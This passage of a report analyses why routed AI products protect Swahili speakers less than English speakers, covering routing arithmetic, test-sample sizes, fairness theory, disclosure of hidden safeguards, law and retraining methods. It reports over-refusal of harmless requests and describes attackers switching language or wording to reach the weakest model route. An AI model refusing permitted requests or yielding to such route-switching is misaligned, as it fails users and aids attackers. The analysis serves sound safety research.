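Changing the router could lower the Swahili rate by more than 7.7 points. If Swahili requests went to the two models in the same proportions as English ones, the Swahili rate would fall by 11.2 points, to 0.90 × 4% + 0.10 × 20% = 5.6%. If the operator left the router alone and made both models as safe in Swahili as in English, the rate would fall by 10.0 points, to 6.8%. The two drops total more than the whole gap because each change reduces the effect of the other. Kitagawa's formula divides this overlap equally between the two causes.

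In *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, Koul (2026) measured both effects for different kinds of English, though for accuracy rather than safety. The router sent short questions to weak models and long ones to strong models. English learners often leave out small words such as articles, which shortens their sentences. Koul compared 37,704 sentences by learners with corrected versions. The router chose a weaker model for the learner's version 1,272 times and a stronger one 474 times. For the other 95%, it chose the same model for both versions.

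Koul then used software to rewrite 279 factual questions in Indian English. The strongest model, a version of Claude Opus, answered 60.2% correctly in standard English and 48.4% in Indian English. Where the router had moved a question to a weaker model, the move made almost no difference to accuracy (34.1% compared with 34.8%), so nearly all the measured loss came from the models. The questions were all short and similar in length, so the router might reduce accuracy more with a wider range of requests.

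### Adding filters

Suppose the operator adds an output filter that catches 90% of harmful answers in English and 60% in Swahili. The share that still reaches users is

- English: 2.6% × (1 − 0.90) = 0.26%
- Swahili: 16.8% × (1 − 0.60) = 6.72%

Both groups are safer, and the gap narrows from 14.2 points to about 6.5. But the ratio between the rates grows from about 6 to about 26, because the filter removes most of the risk in English and a much smaller share of it in Swahili. An operator could report only the gap in points and say that the filter made protection more equal, while a critic could report only the ratio and say the opposite. Publishing the rate for each language avoids this problem.

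This calculation assumes that the filter and the models fail independently, so that the filter catches the same share of harmful answers whichever model wrote them and whatever the request was. But both may fail on the same requests. An unusual Swahili euphemism, for example, could get past a model's safety training and then past the filter. If the filter caught only 30% of the harmful answers that these models give in Swahili, 11.8% of harmful requests would succeed instead of 6.72%.

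To avoid relying on the assumption, the operator can measure the filter on harmful answers from each model in each language. With c(m,g) as the share that the filter catches, the rate becomes

H(g) = Σ π(m|g) · h(m,g) · [1 − c(m,g)]

### The average, the worst-served group and the weakest route

At the 3.3% average, before filters, the product would give harmful answers to about 3,300 of every 100,000 harmful requests in total. For someone who writes only in Swahili, the relevant figure is 16.8%, about five times the average.

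An operator who tries to lower the average unsafe response rate can easily neglect the worst-served group. Halving model A's rate in English would cut the average from 3.3% to 2.5% but would not help Swahili speakers. Sending every Swahili request to model A would cut the Swahili rate from 16.8% to 4%, but it would lower the average less, to 2.7%.

A test sample that matches real traffic has the same weakness. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a large public collection of chatbot use. English accounted for 76.3% of them, while Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. At that rate, an operator would need about 180,000 conversations to get 300 in Arabic. Collecting a fixed number of requests in each language and then weighting the results by each language's share of traffic takes far less work.

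The risk from someone who can choose a route depends on the weakest route they can reach, not on the average or the group rates. A person determined to get a harmful answer can use a translation tool to write in Swahili, whatever language they normally use, which raises their chance of success from 2.6% to 16.8%. If they can also find wording that the router sends to model B, their chance rises to 20%, the rate on the weakest route.

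Trying several routes raises the chance further. Suppose someone puts the same request to both models in both languages. If the four results are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.80 = 31%

The true figure could be between 20% and 34%, depending on how much the failures overlap. The 79% headline figure for GPT-4 in 2023 was a combined rate of this kind.

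The most relevant figure depends on the harm. If an answer mainly endangers the person who asked, as with advice on extreme dieting, each group's rate of unsafe answers is the best guide. If an answer helps someone attack other people, the weakest route matters more, because the victims may never have used the product and a low rate in English doesn't protect them if the attacker can switch to Swahili.

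### How many tests would this take?

If a model's true unsafe response rate is p, the chance that it gives no harmful answers in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an operator runs 300 tests and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Kaur (2026) gives the exact requirement in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* as 299 tests for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

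Even a good model may fail at least once. A model that gives harmful answers at a true rate of 0.5% would give at least one in 300 tests about 78% of the time. If the operator sees one failure, it needs about 475 tests in total to establish the same 1% limit.

A product with four models and 20 languages has 80 combinations of model and language. The table shows the minimum number of tests, assuming none fails.

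| Task | Tests |
|---|---|
| One model in one language, 1% limit | 300 |
| All 80 combinations, 1% limit for each | 24,000 |
| The same, with 95% confidence that all 80 limits hold at once | about 59,000 |
| All 80 combinations, 1% limit for each of ten kinds of harm | 240,000 |
| All 80 combinations, 0.01% limit | about 2.4 million |
| Retesting after replacing one model | 6,000 |
| Retesting after changing a filter that every route uses | 24,000 |

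If each model changes twice a year and the filter changes once, retesting takes 72,000 tests a year at the basic 1% standard. A fallback to a fifth model would add another 20 combinations. The operator doesn't have to repeat these tests when it changes only the router, because it can keep the models' measured rates and work out the new shares. Recording which model the router picks takes little work, since nobody has to generate or grade an answer.

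A model's measured failure rate may change under a new router, though, because the router may send it different requests. Suppose each of the four models fails on a different 1% of Swahili requests. If the router sent each of these requests to the model that fails on it, the system would fail on 4% of Swahili requests. This case is extreme, but it shows why the operator should still run some tests on the complete system.

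Testing only the complete system takes 300 tests per language, or 6,000 in all, to put a 1% limit on each language's failure rate under the current router. But a route that handles 2% of a language's requests would receive only about six of the 300 tests, and six safe answers are consistent with a failure rate of almost 40%. Someone who can choose their route might find such a weakness even if all 300 answers in that language were safe.

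#### When 300 tests count for less

The 3/n rule requires independent tests, and many test sets contain several versions of the same request. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If requests come in families of b similar versions, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a family go together, the effective number of tests is roughly

n / [1 + (b − 1)ρ]

For 300 requests in families of ten, with ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 300 / 1.9, or about 158. A test with no failures would then support an upper limit of about 1.9% on the failure rate, compared with 1% if all 300 requests were independent.

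Asking the same question repeatedly helps find requests that get inconsistent answers, but it doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 attempts 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time. Setting a model's randomness to zero may not remove the risk. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small Google model still failed about 5.5% of the time at that setting. An operator who can collect only 300 answers in Swahili will learn more about the average rate from 300 different requests than from 100 requests asked three times each.

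Weak judges also make a perfect result less informative. If a judge detects only half of the harmful answers in Swahili, finding none in 300 answers supports an upper limit of about 2% on the rate of harmful answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested how well language models judge which of two answers is better in 15 languages. The models did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba.

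A published failure rate of 0% may be hard to use for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that this may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't give the number of tests or explain its rounding. Four failures in 1,000 would round to 0%. Developers that do publish counts can also count different things. In the paper's examples, OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks that its model had 30 attempts to solve.

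A statistical limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. Some difference is inevitable because most real queries are harmless. Researchers outside the companies have no large public collection of real attacks to compare with the test sets.

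#### Comparing versions and looking for rare harms

Checking whether a new model is safer than the old one takes far more tests than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 tests of each model. Repeating this in 20 languages would take about 147,000 tests for a single replacement.

For very rare but catastrophic answers, a larger list of test requests may never be enough. Kaur suggests that skilled red teaming can provide stronger evidence per attempt. Suppose a team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9. It would take about 4,400 safe answers to ordinary test requests to provide equally strong evidence that a model gives unsafe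 answers 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1%.

Those success rates are invented. To estimate the real ones, a developer would have to test the team on systems already known to be safe or unsafe. It would have to do this in each language, because a team that easily breaks unsafe systems in English may fail in Swahili if its members write poor Swahili.

### Would one fixed model be safer?

If the product in the example used model A for everyone, the rates would be 2% in English and 4% in Swahili. Both groups would be safer than with the router, although Swahili speakers might get less fluent answers. Using model B for everyone would raise the rates to 8% and 20%.

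A router can also be safer than any single model. If the operator had a model C with rates of 5% in English and 1% in Swahili, it could send English to A and Swahili to C. Neither group's rate would then exceed 2%, which no single model in the example can achieve. The example doesn't show whether a real router can reliably find such opportunities.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested this with the results of 44 models on 393 harmful requests. Their router estimated from a request's text how likely each model was to give a harmful answer, then picked the model with the lowest risk. It combined two estimates:

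risk score = λ × (model's risk on this request) + (1 − λ) × (model's average risk)

When λ is 1, the router uses only its estimate for the particular request. When λ is 0, it picks the same model for every request. Bhatti and Vaddina set λ using the training data.

They compared the router with the safest single model, which they chose in two ways. First, they picked the model with the lowest unsafe response rate on the training data, as an operator could. Second, they picked the model that did best on the test data. No operator can do that before launch, but some studies of routers use this comparison.

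Choosing the fixed model with hindsight made its unsafe response rate look 0.3 to 3.0 points lower when the researchers split requests randomly between training and testing. When they tested on kinds of harm missing from the training data, this effect grew to between 4.5 and 11.3 points, depending on how many models there were to choose from. The next table comes from a closely related run, also with new kinds of harm.

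| Models to choose from | Best fixed model, chosen with hindsight | Best fixed model, chosen in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router looks much worse than a fixed model chosen with hindsight, and slightly better than one chosen without it. The hindsight model could score 0.0% for harmful answers because Bhatti and Vaddina chose a new one for each group of test requests, and for every group at least one of the 44 models had given no harmful answers.

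Most of the hindsight advantage came from the change in the kinds of harm. With two models and a random division, the model that was safer in training turned out less safe in 6% of cases, by an average of 4 points. With new kinds of harm, this happened in 21% of cases, by an average of 20 points. An operator who picks one model for everyone takes the same risk, because the model that was safest on past requests may not be the safest on future ones.

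The router's small lead over a fixed model chosen in advance is weak evidence for routing, because the tuned router nearly always sent everything to one model. On new kinds of harm, it used more than one model in only 0.5% of the two-model trials and in none of the trials with more models. Its lead came almost entirely from a slightly better choice of that one model.

On familiar kinds of harm, the router used different models for different requests and beat even the hindsight choice by an average of 1.5 to 3.6 points. Routing for safety may therefore work well while requests stay similar to those in the training data.

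The size of these effects is uncertain. Two AI judges graded the answers, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either judge did. With all 44 models and new kinds of harm, the advantage of hindsight was 11.3 points by this measure but 1.2 points using one judge's grades alone. It was also much smaller in other collections of requests, such as AIR-Bench (5,694 requests), where it was about 0.5 points with two models.

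Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, found a similar shortfall in accuracy. They tested eight small models on four sets of exam-style questions. A perfect router, which always picked a model that would answer correctly whenever there was one, would have beaten the best fixed model by 9.7 to 30.7 points. The best practical router achieved only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it gained 2.3 points out of a possible 30.7.

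Using the safest model for everyone can also lead to more refusals of harmless requests. Among the 44 models in Bhatti and Vaddina's set, the one with the lowest unsafe response rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, ranking 37th from least to most over-refusal. An operator who replaced a router with this model might get fewer harmful answers but many more refusals of ordinary questions, such as which household cleaners are dangerous to mix.

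The study's main collections were all in English, so the results don't show whether a router or a fixed model would be safer for Swahili speakers. A router trained on English requests might do as badly on Swahili as this one did on new kinds of harm, or worse, but that is an inference. To test it, researchers could translate the requests, leave one language out of the training data, and compare the router in that language with a fixed model chosen in advance.

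## When is unequal protection unfair, and what must users be told?

A product can be fair even if its failure rate differs between languages. A difference becomes hard to defend when the operator already has a safer route, could use it at a reasonable cost, and gives people on the worse route no way to find out. Some companies now tell users when they switch models, but few publish failure rates for each language, and neither EU nor Chinese law clearly requires them to.

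### Equalising one thing can widen another gap

Groups of users can differ in how often they get harmful answers or needless refusals, how good the help is, and how much control they have over their data. In an invented example, Swahili speakers get harmful answers to 12% of harmful requests and English speakers to 3%. To close the gap, the operator makes its Swahili filter much stricter and runs it in a data centre abroad, the only place where that filter is available.

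| | English | Swahili, before | Swahili, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that get a harmful answer | 3% | 12% | 3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| Harmless requests that get a useful answer | 88% | 77% | 62% |
| Requests that leave the country | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The stricter filter closes the gap in harmful answers, but it widens the gap in needless refusals from 2 points to 20 and the gap in useful answers from 11 to 26. If 10 in every 1,000 Swahili requests are harmful, the filter prevents about one harmful answer and refuses about 178 more harmless requests. That could be justified if the harmful answer would help someone make a nerve agent, but not if it would be a rude joke.

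Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, found a real case of this, though for accuracy rather than safety. Their router took multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu and sent the half on which a small model was least confident to a larger one. On average, 44% of English questions and 52% of Urdu questions went to the larger model. When the researchers instead sent half the questions in each language, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.5% in English and fell from 47.9% to 47.6% in Urdu. Equal access to the larger model therefore widened the accuracy gap from 13.2 to 14.9 percentage points. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, but the same arithmetic would apply to large ones.

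### Does uneven routing wrong the worse-served group?

The argument that unequal protection treats people unfairly rests on three claims: people sent to a less safe model didn't choose it, can't tell they're using it, and bear more risk because of it.

Few people choose their first language. The neighbour in Mombasa could perhaps write in English, but she would have to know that English is safer, and many Swahili speakers don't have the option. This lack of choice matters because it means the operator can't claim that she accepted the risk. It isn't a wrong in itself, since nobody chooses who makes the chips in their phone either.

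Competition may not solve the problem for a Swahili speaker. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of routing methods, describes an analysis by Mahmood that treats routing as a game. The provider sets the routing policy, and the user can respond only by asking again or giving up. If the models that are cheapest for the provider aren't the most useful to the user, the best policy for the provider isn't the best one for the user. A Swahili speaker with few other services to turn to has little power to change that policy by leaving.

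Only some products show users which model handles their request. Users who see the model's name still can't tell from it how often that model gives harmful answers in their language.

The claim about risk is the weakest of the three, because the group that seems disadvantaged doesn't always get worse results. Grok was less safe in English than in Swahili. In Hossen and colleagues' tests, English speakers got the larger model least often in five of nine combinations of test and model family, but had the highest average accuracy.

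Koul also found that the direction of the bias depended on how the router judged difficulty. When 279 factual questions were rewritten in African American English, the router based on length sent 68 to a weaker model and 42 to a stronger one. But a router that used a readability formula moved 2,194 learners' sentences to a stronger model and 1,147 to a weaker one. Claude Opus answered 52.3% of the factual questions correctly in African American English, compared with 60.2% in standard English. As with Indian English, the measured loss came from the models, not the router.

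An operator therefore has to measure the risk for each group, and should also consider people who never use the product, because they can bear the extra risk too. For example, a fraudster who gets the assistant's help writing a convincing message in Swahili will probably send it to Swahili speakers.

#### Does it matter that nobody intended the gap?

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* points out that a router that minimises cost can create these differences without anyone deciding that Swahili speakers should have worse protection. The gap can also sustain itself, and English started far ahead. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes a cycle in which languages with more text on the web get better models, which attract users and investment that lead to further improvements.

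Help may be worse in ways that are hard to notice. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) compared 17 languages and found that models learned new facts less efficiently and accurately in low-resource languages. They also tended to resist false information better in high-resource languages. If a health ministry withdraws a medicine, for example, a model might report this in English but still recommend the medicine in Swahili.

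*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) calls such gaps a form of epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a source or user of knowledge. One kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a group lacks the shared concepts it needs to make sense of its experience or explain it to others. For example, if a company's list of harms has no category for a local form of abuse, the filter may miss it, and a victim who wants to report the answer may find no option that describes what happened. Another kind, testimonial injustice, occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. It fits this case less well because a router has no attitude towards the speaker.

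An operator that unintentionally gives some users weaker protection deserves less blame at first, but lack of intent is a poor excuse once the operator has measured the gap or chosen not to look for it.

### What can justify a difference?

A weaker local model may be better than no service at all. A pregnant woman who can ask questions by text message in Swahili may be much better off, even if the model makes more mistakes than the best English one. This is a strong defence for a small charity that can afford only one model, but a weak one for a company that already runs a safer model and sends Swahili requests elsewhere to save money. The service should be compared with the best one the operator could reasonably provide, which for some products might include telling the user to call a clinic.

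Law and culture can also justify different answers. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which some people in South-East Asia use as an insult for a person of Asian descent who has adopted Western values, so a filter that treats the word the same way everywhere will make mistakes in some places. Fairness here means applying the same standard of care, which can lead to different answers. But this justification applies only to harms that depend on the place. It doesn't explain why a model gives instructions for a poison more readily in one language than in another. A censorship law may explain why a company withholds political information, but withholding it may still be unfair to the people who wanted it.

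Some users get too much protection. A person whose harmless medical questions are constantly refused is badly served even if the system never gives an unsafe answer. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) tested five leading models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless but suspicious-looking requests in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Two models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, accepted harmful requests significantly more often in languages with less text on the web, but none of the five refused harmless requests significantly more often in those languages. An operator therefore can't assume that the users who get too many harmful answers are also the ones who get too many refusals.

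### Why equal rates are the wrong target

An operator could make its product equal across languages by making it worse for English speakers. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" and argue that common methods for making algorithms fair often produce it. Many of these methods measure fairness only as the gap between groups, so a system can count as fair if it fails every group equally often. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare levelling down to the decision by Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

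Theories of fair distribution disagree about what should replace equality. The table shows the unsafe response rates of three imaginary products, assuming that 95% of harmful requests are in English.

| | English | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | 7% | 7% | 7.0% |
| Product Y | 2% | 6% | 2.2% |
| Product Z | 1% | 8% | 1.4% |

A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, would consider product X better in one respect, even though Y is safer for both groups. An operator who wants the lowest average would pick Z. Someone who follows the maximin rule, which compares options by how the worst-off group does, would pick Y. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, would prefer Y to Z only if they counted a harmful answer in Swahili more than 9.5 times as heavily as one in English.

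Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group. For unsafe responses, that means

H(g) ≤ t for every language group g

where H(g) is the group's unsafe response rate and t is the highest rate the operator will accept. With t at 7%, Z fails, while X and Y pass. The operator could then choose Y because it is safer for everyone than X.

The proposal concerned classifiers, such as those used in cancer screening, but it suits routed products well. It gives the operator a reason to improve the worst route, and the operator gains nothing by making the best one worse. It also needs a matching limit on over-refusal, or a product could pass by refusing everything. Choosing t is the hard part, because a rate of 7% might be tolerable for mildly bad diet advice but indefensible for help with a biological weapon.

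A minimum standard also leaves out some of what people object to in unequal treatment. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss harms such as stigma and "unequal concern", which people can suffer even when the material difference is small. Few Swahili speakers would have much to complain about if a company's failure rates were 0.1% in English and 0.2% in Swahili, but they have a reasonable complaint if it tested English thoroughly and never tested Swahili, even if the true rates turn out to be equal.

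### Telling users which route they got

The first version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had one safeguard that users couldn't see, which applied to requests about building advanced AI. In its announcement on 9 June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to Opus 4.8. It didn't mention the hidden safeguard in the announcement's section on classifiers, but described it in the 319-page system card.

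Ready (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling users, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect 0.03% of developers. Ready objected that a developer who got bad advice couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

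The news article *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the original safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the system card had ruled out any switch. The answer really did come from Fable 5, so a label naming the model would have been accurate but would still have misled the user.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. It apologised and called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff".

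The company also said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. This is a serious argument, since secrecy does make some safeguards harder to get around. But it addresses only the number of people wrongly affected, and secrecy makes the mistake worse for each of them. They may act on worse advice without knowing it, when a visible fallback would have let them rephrase the question, complain or use another product.

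Anthropic's apps now show a notice when Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 switches models, and they label the answer with the model that wrote it. OpenAI disclosed less when it tested its safety routing in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that the switch could last for a single message and became obvious only to people who asked. That helps users who already suspect a switch, but most people would have no reason to ask.

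#### Receipts for routes

*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a standard record, called a "route receipt", for every answer. Its required fields include the time, whether a fallback occurred, whether a safety measure intervened, the general region of processing, and which details the provider has withheld. Optional fields include the model the user requested and the one that answered. The receipt wouldn't reveal the model's reasoning or the router's code.

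Schmalbach compared the public documentation of eight platforms and serving systems in April 2026. All exposed some of this information, but none offered a complete record a user could keep. Amazon Bedrock, for example, returned the name of the model its router picked, but Schmalbach found no record of the region that handled each request.

A receipt could show the neighbour in Mombasa that her question went to a smaller model in another country, but not whether that model was less safe in Swahili. To judge that, she would also need the model's test results in Swahili, though more realistically a journalist or consumer group would check them on behalf of people like her. Receipts could also help attackers find weak routes, although an attacker can already compare answers in several languages. A receipt would have exposed the original Fable 5 safeguard only if Anthropic had filled in the safety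 field honestly.

### Reporting safety by language

Developers have often not published those results. Of the 24 system reports that Yong and colleagues examined in May 2025, only five described multilingual safety training and red teaming. Developers have since replaced most of the models in those reports. The newer system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers seven languages, but its headline figures combine them.

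Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from major language-technology conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. Safety papers that studied only English outnumbered those that covered other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they had studied, so a reader could easily assume that their results apply to a model in any language.

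The cost of basic testing doesn't explain the lack of published safety figures for each language. Kanepajs and colleagues paid about $135 in API fees for all 24,000 answers in their test of 24 languages. Good translations and human checks cost more, but they are necessary. Of 19 harmful requests that models accepted in Latvian, two had become harmless in translation. Even if a model refused all of 100 harmful requests in a language, that would show only that its failure rate was probably below about 3%. Still, a rough published figure for Latvian would be more informative to a Latvian user than an average over languages she doesn't speak.

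Kanepajs and colleagues recommend that the EU require developers of the most powerful models to report how capable each model is in the 24 official EU languages and how vulnerable it is to jailbreaks in any language. They advise against setting a pass mark at first, because no authoritative test exists. Disclosure would let people compare models and give developers a reason to improve them, and regulators could add limits later.

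### What the law requires

No rule in the table requires a company to publish an unsafe response rate for each language.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Bearing on language |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's developer | Requires records of testing, but lists no languages |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that supplies the system | Requires, where appropriate, information on performance for particular groups |
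| EU AI Act, chatbots | The company that supplies the system | Requires notice that the user is dealing with AI, but not which model |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law | Bans discrimination based on language |
| EU Racial Equality Directive | Suppliers of goods and services to the public | Doesn't list language, but covers rules that indirectly disadvantage an ethnic group |
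| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses that deal with consumers | Has a rule on the language of after-sales service, but none on AI models |
| Constitution of Kenya, Article 27 | The state and private parties | Bans direct and indirect discrimination based on language |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | The service provider | Name ethnicity and region among the grounds for discrimination, but not language |

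The AI Act treats models and systems separately, so in a routed product, the model with the weakest refusals could be subject to the fewest legal duties. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a small model adapted to Swahili probably took far fewer. Its developer may also be exempt from the ordinary documentation duties if the model is released under a free and open licence. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

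The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties. Its safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models and doesn't set a maximum failure rate for each language.

The duties for high-risk systems come closer to what users of a routed product need, because information on "groups" could include results for speakers of a language. These duties cover uses such as hiring and asylum decisions, not ordinary chatbots. An organisation that only uses such a system (a "deployer" in the Act) must follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so they may not apply yet.

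Kanepajs and colleagues argue that failing to keep models safe in every language could violate the Charter's ban on language discrimination. That argument is strongest against a public body, such as a benefits office with a chatbot. A claim against a private company would more likely rely on the Racial Equality Directive, which allows an indirect disadvantage only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A company might fail that test if it sent Swahili requests to a less safe model to save money, but might pass if that model were the only one that wrote good Swahili. The Kenyan constitution explicitly bans language discrimination, including by private parties, so the neighbour in Mombasa may have a clearer claim than a Swahili speaker in Paris. How courts would apply any of these rules to a router is uncertain.

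Consumer law depends more on what the company promised. EU law bans companies from misleading consumers by omitting information that an average consumer needs to make a purchase decision. A company that sold access to a named model and secretly gave some customers a weaker one would clearly risk breaking this rule. It would be harder to challenge a company that sold "an assistant" without ever naming a model.

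China's rules focus on the service that reaches the public. Apple's Shanghai company reportedly holds the registration for Apple Intelligence there, although Alibaba supplies the larger model. A Chinese technical standard for generative AI services also sets numerical limits of the kind Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend. A service must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, which cover politically forbidden subjects as well as dangerous ones, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These limits apply to the whole service rather than to each language. If 95% of the questions it should refuse were in Mandarin and 5% in Tibetan, a service could refuse 98% of the Mandarin questions but only 40% of the Tibetan ones and still meet the first limit, with 95.1% refused overall.

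## What narrows the gap between languages?

Safety training in several languages can reduce a model's harmful answers. In one experiment, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe response rate in Swahili from 37.8% to 5.7%. But training improves one model at a time, and a routed product can also be uneven because its models differ or its filters work badly in some languages. To fix those problems, an operator has to change the filters or the routing rules, then retest the product in each language.

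### Training the parts of a model that refuse

Safety training acts on the within-model gap. A method from August 2026 builds on the refusals that a model already gives in English. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, worked in four steps:

1. They scored each neuron (a single value inside one of the model's layers) by how much it contributed to refusing 802 harmful requests and to answering 1,000 ordinary ones. They kept neurons in the top 3% of their layer for refusals but not for ordinary answers.
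2. They linked neurons in neighbouring layers that tended to be active together on harmful requests, or where changing one strongly affected the next. They call the linked neurons a "safety pathway", and each language has its own.
3. They compared each language's pathway with the English one to find the part that both share.
4. They trained the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, in English and in translation, but changed only the parameters attached to the English pathway.

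The last step uses a mask, m:

change in parameters = −η (m ⊙ ∇L)

∇L is the gradient of the error on the refusal examples, and η is again the step size. The mask is 1 for parameters in the English pathway and 0 for all others, so more than 99% of the model stays the same.

The shared neurons seem to matter for refusals. Replacing their activity with its average level on ordinary requests raised Qwen3 8B's unsafe response rate on translated AdvBench requests from 32.5% to 91.7%. Doing the same to random neurons left the rate at about 32%.

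The table shows unsafe response rates for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Language | Before | After DPO | After training the safety pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 2.0% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 10.8% |
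| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 5.7% |

DPO helped in four of the five languages but hardly at all in Swahili. The new method helped in all five but didn't make them equally safe. Bengali speakers were about three times as likely as English speakers to get a harmful answer before it was applied and more than eight times as likely afterward, because the rate fell in both languages but proportionally more in English.

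Choosing the right neurons explains only part of the improvement. Miao and colleagues also trained random neurons, the whole model, and a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA). These are the average unsafe response rates on MultiJail in 12 languages:

| Model | Before | Random neurons | Whole model | LoRA | Safety pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
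| Qwen3 8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 24.5% | 24.9% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 5.9% | 5.0% |

Training random neurons gave Llama most of the benefit, so the extra examples probably mattered more for that model than the choice of neurons. For Qwen3, only training the safety pathway worked well. For Gemma, LoRA worked just as well and didn't require a search for neurons.

The method had little effect on ordinary abilities. Llama's score on maths problems in several languages rose from 40.7% to 40.9%, and its score on a broad exam fell from 51.9% to 51.4%. Training the whole model weakened ordinary abilities more.

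The effect on over-refusal was mixed. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, originally written in English, refusals fell from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. On multilingual exam questions, refusals stayed below 0.6%, but few exam questions resemble the one about mixing household cleaners. A developer would still need to check whether the retrained model refuses that question in Swahili.

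### Translated examples or local ones?

This method worked better when Miao and colleagues added translations to the English examples. The unsafe response rate on MultiJail fell from 3.9% to 2.3% for Gemma and from 23.4% to 8.3% for Qwen3.

Training examples in one language can also help in others. Gemma's rate in Bengali fell from 13.0% to 7.3% after training that included no Bengali. This could help speakers of languages without safety data, but the five languages in that test all have far more text than Bashkir or Tajik. Ivanova found that how well the refusal direction transfers depends on how well the source language is aligned.

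*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* compared training on English examples with training on examples in 12 European languages. The researchers took two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals had been deliberately removed and trained each with DPO, using either 2,889 examples in English or 2,889 in each of the 12 languages.

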